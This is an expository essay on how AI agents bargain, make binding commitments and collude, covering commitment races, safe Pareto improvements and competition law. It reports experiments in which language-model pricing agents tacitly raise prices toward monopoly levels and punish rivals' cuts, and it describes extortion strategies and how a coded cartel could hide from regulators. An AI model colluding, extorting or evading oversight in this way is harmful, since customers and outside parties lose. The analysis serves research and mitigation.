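In a repeated game, the folk theorem allows almost any division of the surplus. Dilip Abreu and David Pearce showed in 2007 that reputations for stubbornness can select one division if the players can also sign binding contracts. In their model, two equally patient players earn payoffs in every round while they bargain over a contract for the rest of the game. Each has some chance of being one of many stubborn types. As that chance approaches zero, the players' payoffs approach those in an older theory by John Nash, in which each side chooses what it will do until there is a deal. If the players can transfer money, they then split the gain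 from a deal equally.

In the parts trade, suppose each side can only refuse to trade. Both get 0 without a deal, so they split the surplus of 60 equally, at a price of 70. Now suppose the supplier can also withhold repairs on earlier batches if there is no deal, which would cost the buyer 25 per round and the supplier 5. A deal then adds 90, the surplus of 60 plus 30 in avoided losses. Splitting this equally leaves each side 45 better off than with no deal, so the supplier earns 40 and the buyer 20, at a price of 80.

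The supplier gains 10, which is half the difference between the harm it can do and what it would lose by doing it. It rarely has to carry out the threat, so a record of completed trades would not show why the price was high.

The result depends on what the players believe about stubborn types. If different types can look alike at first, almost any efficient division is possible again.

### Extortion in repeated dealing

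In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that in a long Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who remembers only the last round can force a fixed relationship between the two players' scores, whatever the other player does. The first player can use this to extort the other.

With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. Whatever the other player does, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. Suppose A follows two rules:

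- If B cooperated last round, cooperate with probability 80%.
- If B defected last round, defect.

Each time B cooperates, it gives up 1 and gets back 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, a gain of 0.6. A receives 2 and gives up 0.8 on average, a gain of 1.2. A's gain over mutual defection is therefore always twice B's. B does best by cooperating every time, which gives B 1.6 per round and A 2.2.

A supplier could do something similar by delivering only 65% of the batches the buyer pays for. The buyer would average 5 per round (0.65 × 100 − 60), which is still better than not trading. The supplier would average 34 instead of 20, but their combined surplus would fall from 60 to 39.

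Extortion works on a partner that adjusts its behaviour to get the highest immediate payoff, as many learning agents do. A partner that recognises the pattern can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, refusing lowers A's payoff by 1.2 per round and B's by only 0.6. When two players both use A's rules, each reciprocates the other's cooperation only 80% of the time, so cooperation eventually dies out and both end up with a payoff of 1 per round.

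### Smart contracts that create a leader

A smart contract can make an otherwise empty threat believable by carrying it out automatically. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a game as a tree of possible moves and a contract as a cut that removes some of its owner's later moves.

If one player can deploy a contract before play begins, the game provably becomes a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits before the other chooses. In one example, the second player accepts an outcome in which it loses 1 and the first player gains 1, because the first player's contract would otherwise impose unlimited losses on both.

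Suppose A and B again have 100 to divide, but only A can deploy a contract. The contract takes over A's power to sign and rejects any deal that gives A less than 99, so B does better by accepting 1 than by getting nothing.

B's own contract may not protect it if A deploys first, because A's contract can respond to what B's contract contains. A's contract could commit A to accept 99 if B has deployed nothing and to refuse every deal otherwise, so B would lose its last 1 by deploying a contract. The order of deployment may be the only difference between the two agents' positions.

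Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach also showed that computing the equilibrium becomes infeasible in general as the number of contracts grows. An agent could therefore deploy a contract without being able to tell how others will interact with it.

In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023), Daji Landis and Nikolaj Schwartzbach describe an attack in which one bidder commits to a strategy that gets it an item for free and leads the others to enter a free lottery for the remaining items. The other bidders go along because a chance of a free item is better than paying close to its full value, and the auctioneer loses most of its revenue.

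These attacks fail if the attacker can get around its own contract, for example by sending a second agent to trade.

### Racing to commit

If the first agent to commit gets most of the surplus, every agent has a reason to commit early. Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument about future AI systems in his essay *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). His argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents give in to credible threats because refusing would leave them worse off, and they make threats whenever they expect the other side to give in without retaliating. An agent that commits early can therefore control much of what agents that commit later do.

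Which agent counts as committing first depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, not on clock time. Once an agent has committed, nothing it learns later can lead it to concede. It therefore has a reason to commit before thinking carefully or learning much about the other side, although the agents as a group would gain by waiting.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they disagree about what counts as bullying. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

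Agents committed to different standards of fairness can make incompatible claims. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing time, but A can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives B twice as much as A because B can use twice as much, so B gets about 67 and A about 33. If A has committed to the first standard and B to the second, their claims add up to about 117. By each agent's standard the other is demanding too much, and neither can back down.

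One objection is that such capable systems would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may lead them to choose before they are wise enough to see the problem. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. He answers that an AI system might change its own code to bind itself much more firmly than a person can, and might have less reason to fear for its reputation. He says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is big.

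For trading agents, reputation and the option of finding another partner should weaken the incentive to race to commit first. A buyer of parts can often turn to another supplier, which limits what a supplier can gain by refusing to accept less than 99. The argument that agents will race is stronger when two agents depend on each other and the stakes are high.

### Programs that respond to the other side's demand

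An agent doesn't have to choose between making a rigid demand and giving in to whoever commits first. It can commit to a program that reacts to how the other side bargains. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), describes how this might work. He is a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies conflict between AI systems. His model has two phases:

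1. **Before bargaining:** each agent can commit to limits on how it will bargain, find out about the other's commitments, or spend more time preparing. This phase ends once both agents know which program the other has chosen.
2. **Bargaining:** the programs exchange demands, along with what each will do if talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. Otherwise, each follows its plan for failure.

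An agent might use a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other agent's program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if the two disagree. An opponent that knows this gains nothing by committing to demand 70%, because the program would fight rather than accept 30%.

But the opponent may have committed to 70% before learning about the program. In the model, an agent can protect itself by refusing to look at the opponent's commitments until it can make its own. If the opponent knows this, it can't expect to influence the agent by committing early. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because both sides might refuse to look.

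An opponent can exploit an agent that it knows will drop a commitment on meeting an incompatible one. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers two agents that each lock in a demand for 60% before seeing that the other has done the same. Each could instead have committed to 60% only if the demands were compatible. But an opponent that knew about this condition could demand more and wait for the agent to back down, so each has a reason to keep its commitment unconditional.

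DiGiovanni's model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information. It covers two agents at a time, so it does not explicitly model reputation. It does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, and they can still choose programs that deadlock.

In practice, AI systems may have difficulty verifying each other's programs. Leskelä suggests that people may be better at recognising honesty in each other than AI systems trained in very different ways, because people share an evolutionary history. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that better transparency also has a drawback, because it can make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

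### Making disagreement less costly

Another response accepts that agents may make incompatible demands and tries to reduce the damage. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however the agents would otherwise have bargained. The parties don't need to agree on what is fair or predict who would have won.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or give it up. By default, the representatives can send armies, and if both demand the desert, the countries go to war.

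The countries instead tell their representatives to send only unarmed leaders and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as being as bad as war, perhaps by tying the representatives' pay to the outcome. The table lists country A's payoff first.

| What the representatives do | By default | As the new instructions value it | What the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
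| Only A demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only B demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have agreed, nothing changes. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of losing 3. For instance, if each representative makes a demand a quarter of the time, each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know this probability to see that the change can't leave them worse off.

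The argument holds only if the representatives ignore any option that is always worse than another and play two games the same way when the games differ only in their labels. Each country's instruction must also apply only if the other country gives the matching one, because a country that disarmed alone would face an army. Both countries must be able to see the instructions and rely on them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify only afterwards.

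If the countries choose their representatives after agreeing to the new rules, each has a reason to pick a more aggressive one, because it knows that a clash is harmless. The other country might foresee this and refuse the rules. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers it important that joining such a scheme doesn't lead an agent to raise its demands.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when each agent would choose to take part in renegotiation. In its example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second slot is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. A renegotiation program first works out what would happen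 if both assistants bargained as usual. If they would insist on different slots, and both programs propose the same better outcome, such as the third slot, the assistants take it. Otherwise, they bargain as usual.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, agents have no reason to avoid such programs. They also showed that each agent can be guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, which here is 1. The agents must be able to read each other's programs and must choose them independently. They must also believe that the other side won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since said that one of the paper's programs needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which other agents could exploit.

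The guarantee helps little in some negotiations. If two agents can divide 100 in any way they like, each agent's worst efficient outcome is getting nothing, which is no better than deadlock. The guarantee helps most when conflict is worse than giving in completely, as in a war.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose bringing in an outside investor, which can help with such divisions. Suppose the two agents that can each demand 70 would deadlock 16% of the time. They agree that whenever their demands would have deadlocked, they will instead give the whole 100 to the investor. In return, the investor pays each agent 8 at the start. The agents still get none of the 100 in those cases, so they have no new reason to demand more. But each is 8 better off whatever happens, and its average payoff rises from 42 to 50.

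The agents can't keep the 100 themselves, because a demand for 70 would then carry no risk. The investor also has to trust its estimate of how often the agents would deadlock. Two agents that could secretly coordinate would take the 16 and then never make clashing demands.

### Whether language models bargain this way

There is little evidence on whether language-model agents lock in demands to gain an advantage over each other. In CT-Bench, some models proposed very unequal terms, but they could still change those offers. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, the agents that most often tried to exploit their opponents had instructions that allowed deception.

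The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It intends to start with conversations and move on to negotiations in which agents delegate to subagents. So far it has reported only its informal experience that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material.

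Agents can deadlock even if they don't understand this theory. Suppose a supplier gives its agent a minimum price of 75, a buyer gives its agent a maximum of 65, and neither firm answers messages during the negotiation. Each firm set its limit to get a better price, but the agents can't agree on one, so the firms lose the whole surplus of 60.

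## Binding agreements that harm people outside the deal

A deal that two agents make and keep can harm people who had no part in it, whereas a deadlock harms the agents' own principals. The surplus of 60 in the parts trade counts only what the buyer and the supplier gain. Dafoe and colleagues warn that agents can use their skill at cooperating to exclude others. The clearest example is a deal between competing sellers that harms their customers.

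### A cartel that keeps its promises

Suppose two supplier agents sell identical batches that cost 40 each. In every round, one buyer values a batch at 100 and another values it at 60. If the suppliers compete, they undercut each other until the price is close to 40, and the buyers gain 80 in total. If the suppliers agree to charge 95, the first buyer gains only 5 and the second buys nothing. The agreement gains the suppliers 55 and loses the buyers 75. The difference of 20 is what the second buyer would have gained by buying a batch at the competitive price.

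The no-cheating condition, g ≤ q(B + δV), also applies to the suppliers' promise to each other. If each is equally likely to get the order, each averages 27.50 per round. A supplier that secretly charges 94 is certain to get the order and earns 54, a gain of 26.50. Once the other finds out, both go back to charging about 40 and earn almost nothing. At δ = 0.5, the lost future profits are worth 27.50, which is more than the gain, so neither supplier cheats. Repeated dealing alone can therefore sustain this cartel at a δ where honest trade required a penalty of at least 20 to stop a supplier from keeping a buyer's prepayment.

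### How commitment raises prices without an agreement

The suppliers may not need to agree. Suppose the first charges 95 and uses software that immediately matches any lower price. If the second cuts its price to 94, it still gets only half the orders and averages 27 instead of 27.50, so it has no reason to cut, even if it never expects to compete with the first supplier again.

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied sellers whose software reacts to rivals at different speeds. They collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large US online retailers. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. The fast retailers tended to respond within days when a weekly one changed a price.

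In their simplest example, each of two sellers sells a quantity equal to 1, minus its own price, plus its rival's price. Production costs nothing. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1. Now suppose seller 2 can react immediately. Its most profitable reply to a price p₁ is (1 + p₁)/2, so seller 1 can expect to sell

1 − p₁ + (1 + p₁)/2 = 1.5 − 0.5p₁.

Seller 1 earns the most by charging 1.50, and seller 2 replies with 1.25. Seller 1 keeps its price high because seller 2 would follow any cut.

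| | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Seller 2 reacts immediately | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |
| Both react by a fixed rule | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

In the last row, each seller commits to charging 1 plus a third of its rival's price. Both end up at 1.50, the price a single owner of both firms would charge. If seller 1 could cut its price to 1.25 while its rival stayed at 1.50, its profit would rise to 1.56. But the rule would lower the rival's price to about 1.42, so seller 1 would earn only 1.46. The rule doesn't threaten a price war, and Brown and MacKay point out that someone without detailed knowledge of demand couldn't distinguish it from an ordinary competitive response.

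Brown and MacKay proved that simple rules of this kind can support almost any pair of prices, not just high ones. They expect prices above the competitive level partly because simulated sellers that learned by trial and error usually ended up charging them.

In a 2021 draft of the paper, Brown and MacKay fitted a version of the model to the five retailers. In the fitted model, average prices were 5.2% higher than if all five had set prices at the same time, the retailers' profits were 9.6% higher, and consumers' gains from buying were 4.1% lower. These figures depend heavily on the model, because nobody observed the same retailers without their software. Brown and MacKay also had to estimate market shares from Google searches.

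One seller can do more damage if its software is both fast and committed for a long time. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) describes a case where the rival cares only about its current profit, so ordinary collusion is impossible. The fast seller sets its software to undercut the rival immediately if the rival charges less than a target price, so the rival does best by charging the target. The fast seller can earn more than its share of a cartel's profit, and customers can end up worse off than under a cartel.

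This can work even against a rival that knows nothing about the software and adjusts its price by trial and error. When the rival tries a lower price, the fast seller lowers its own, so the rival wins few customers and learns that price cuts are unprofitable.

### Language models that set prices

Simple learning programs can learn to charge high prices without being designed to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), competing sellers used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much each action will earn, and learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, they punished the cut for a while, then gradually returned to high prices. But Q-learning takes long and costly training, and competitors can exploit it.

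In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would do the same without such training. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each saw both sellers' recent prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The agents could not send messages. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit but did not mention cooperating with or punishing the other seller.

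The experiment had 21 runs with each of two prompts. The first prompt included an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability", and the second included a statement that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, and the first brought total profits close to those of a monopoly.

To see whether fear of a price war contributed, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs at earlier points and replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Across 3,024 restarts, the next price rose by an average of about 5% of the markup a monopoly would charge. This shows that such plans can affect prices, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war. The agents also tended to lower their prices for several periods after a rival cut its price, as they would if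 they were punishing the rival.

A later version of the paper reports that the results also hold for the newer model GPT-5.2. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and found weaker results. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive price.

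### When high prices break down

Two copies of one model with the same instructions may coordinate unusually easily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They prompted patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and impatient agents to focus on immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
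|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

An agent that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably detect a price cut, so its threat to punish cuts is weak. That would explain the fall to 7%. The difference in model size had little effect because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also reports that differences between sellers do not reliably prevent collusion.

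How a firm deploys a model can matter as much as the model itself. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher market in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Most ordinary learning programs eventually brought the price close to cost, although some took up to 10 million periods.

Language-model agents that saw the full history of their rival's prices and chose a price every period kept prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of past results. Every 25 periods, they set the probability of each price, and a program drew the prices from those probabilities. When these agents played each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. In markets that mixed types of deployment, one agent could hold its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both still charged more than cost.

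Bichler and colleagues also found that language-model agents earned more than ordinary learning programs when they competed, because they adapted faster. So a firm could have good reason to adopt one even if it had no interest in colluding.

### Agreements between sellers

None of these experiments let sellers sign an enforceable agreement. The high prices came from agents responding to each other, which economists call tacit collusion. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (Veras Neves and Bussmann, 2026) came closer by letting some agents communicate, but a message alone doesn't bind its sender. Fish and colleagues also cite work by Banchio and Mantegazza in which Q-learning bidders divided the items in an auction among themselves without an agreement.

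Two sellers that can each charge a high or a low price face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which "cooperating" means keeping the price high. In Tewolde and colleagues' CoopEval tests, language models that could write contracts got most of the possible gain from cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The same contracts could work just as well for sellers keeping prices high. This evidence is indirect, because the players in CoopEval had no customers to harm, and agents might behave differently if they recognised the deal as price fixing. Researchers could test this by giving the same payoffs to agents that know they are sellers.

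### What competition law prohibits

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, so it also covers coordination short of a formal agreement. If two supplier agents sign a contract to charge 95, their firms can't escape liability by blaming the software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the firm's control, much like an employee.

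The law treats parallel prices differently from agreed prices. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court repeated that parallel conduct is not unlawful in itself. The EU's Court of Justice has also accepted that firms may adapt to their competitors' conduct, provided they decide independently. Agents like those in Fish and colleagues' experiment, which never communicated, might therefore raise prices as much as a cartel without breaking these rules. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because "collusion" has a specific meaning in competition law.

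Public commitments are harder to classify. The price-matching supplier deters its rival only if the rival knows about the software, but announcing the rule may look like an invitation to collude. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients to say nothing publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could treat such statements as communication with competitors.

The fast seller in Brown and MacKay's 2025 paper needs no cooperation from its rival, so a ban on agreements doesn't fit its conduct well. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that legal scholars have focused on collusion and overlooked harm from pricing algorithms that compete. Rules against monopolies can apply to one firm acting alone, but generally only if it has considerable market power.

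Garra tested three ways to bring prices down. A warning in the prompt lowered them, but with the first prompt they stayed above the competitive level. Charging the agents expected damages brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that chose its prices at random worked best. The damages followed a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on. A fixed fine doesn't change that price, because the fine is the same however much the cartel overcharges.

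This was one model in a simulated market, and Garra calls the evidence preliminary. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes another team's experiment in which enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not. However, Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to instructions to avoid collusion. The firm could delete such a prompt at any time, just as it could delete instructions to keep a contract.

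### The same tools serve honest traders and cartels

Article 101 also makes prohibited agreements void, so a cartel member can't sue another for cutting its price. Cartels have had to rely on threats and future profits. A smart contract could hold a deposit from each supplier and, if one priced below 95, pay its deposit to the other without involving a court. At δ = 0.25, the two suppliers' future profits are too small to hold their cartel together, but a deposit of 18 from each would be enough.

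Better records help a cartel in the same way. If secret discounts are discovered only half the time, the suppliers at δ = 0.5 need a deposit of at least 25.50, but they need none if they always see each other's prices. Keppo and colleagues connect their result on unequal data to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department targeted information sharing between competitors.

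Designers can reduce this conflict by controlling who sees which information and when. A buyer deciding whether to prepay needs to know whether a supplier delivered its earlier orders, but not what other buyers paid. A marketplace could publish delivery records and keep prices private. It could also publish prices late. At δ = 0.5, if each supplier learned the other's price one round late, a cheating supplier could undercut twice before the other reacted. It would gain 39.75 and lose 13.75, so the cartel would fail without a deposit. The delay works only if the other supplier can't infer the price cut from its lost orders.

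A tamper-evident log of offers and contracts would help regulators establish whether two agents had agreed on a price or had merely reacted to each other. A cartel written in code would also leave unusually clear evidence, unless its members used zero-knowledge proofs to show each other that they were charging the agreed price while hiding their prices from everyone else. A marketplace could prevent this by requiring that a regulator be able to read any contract between competing sellers, even if other sellers cannot.
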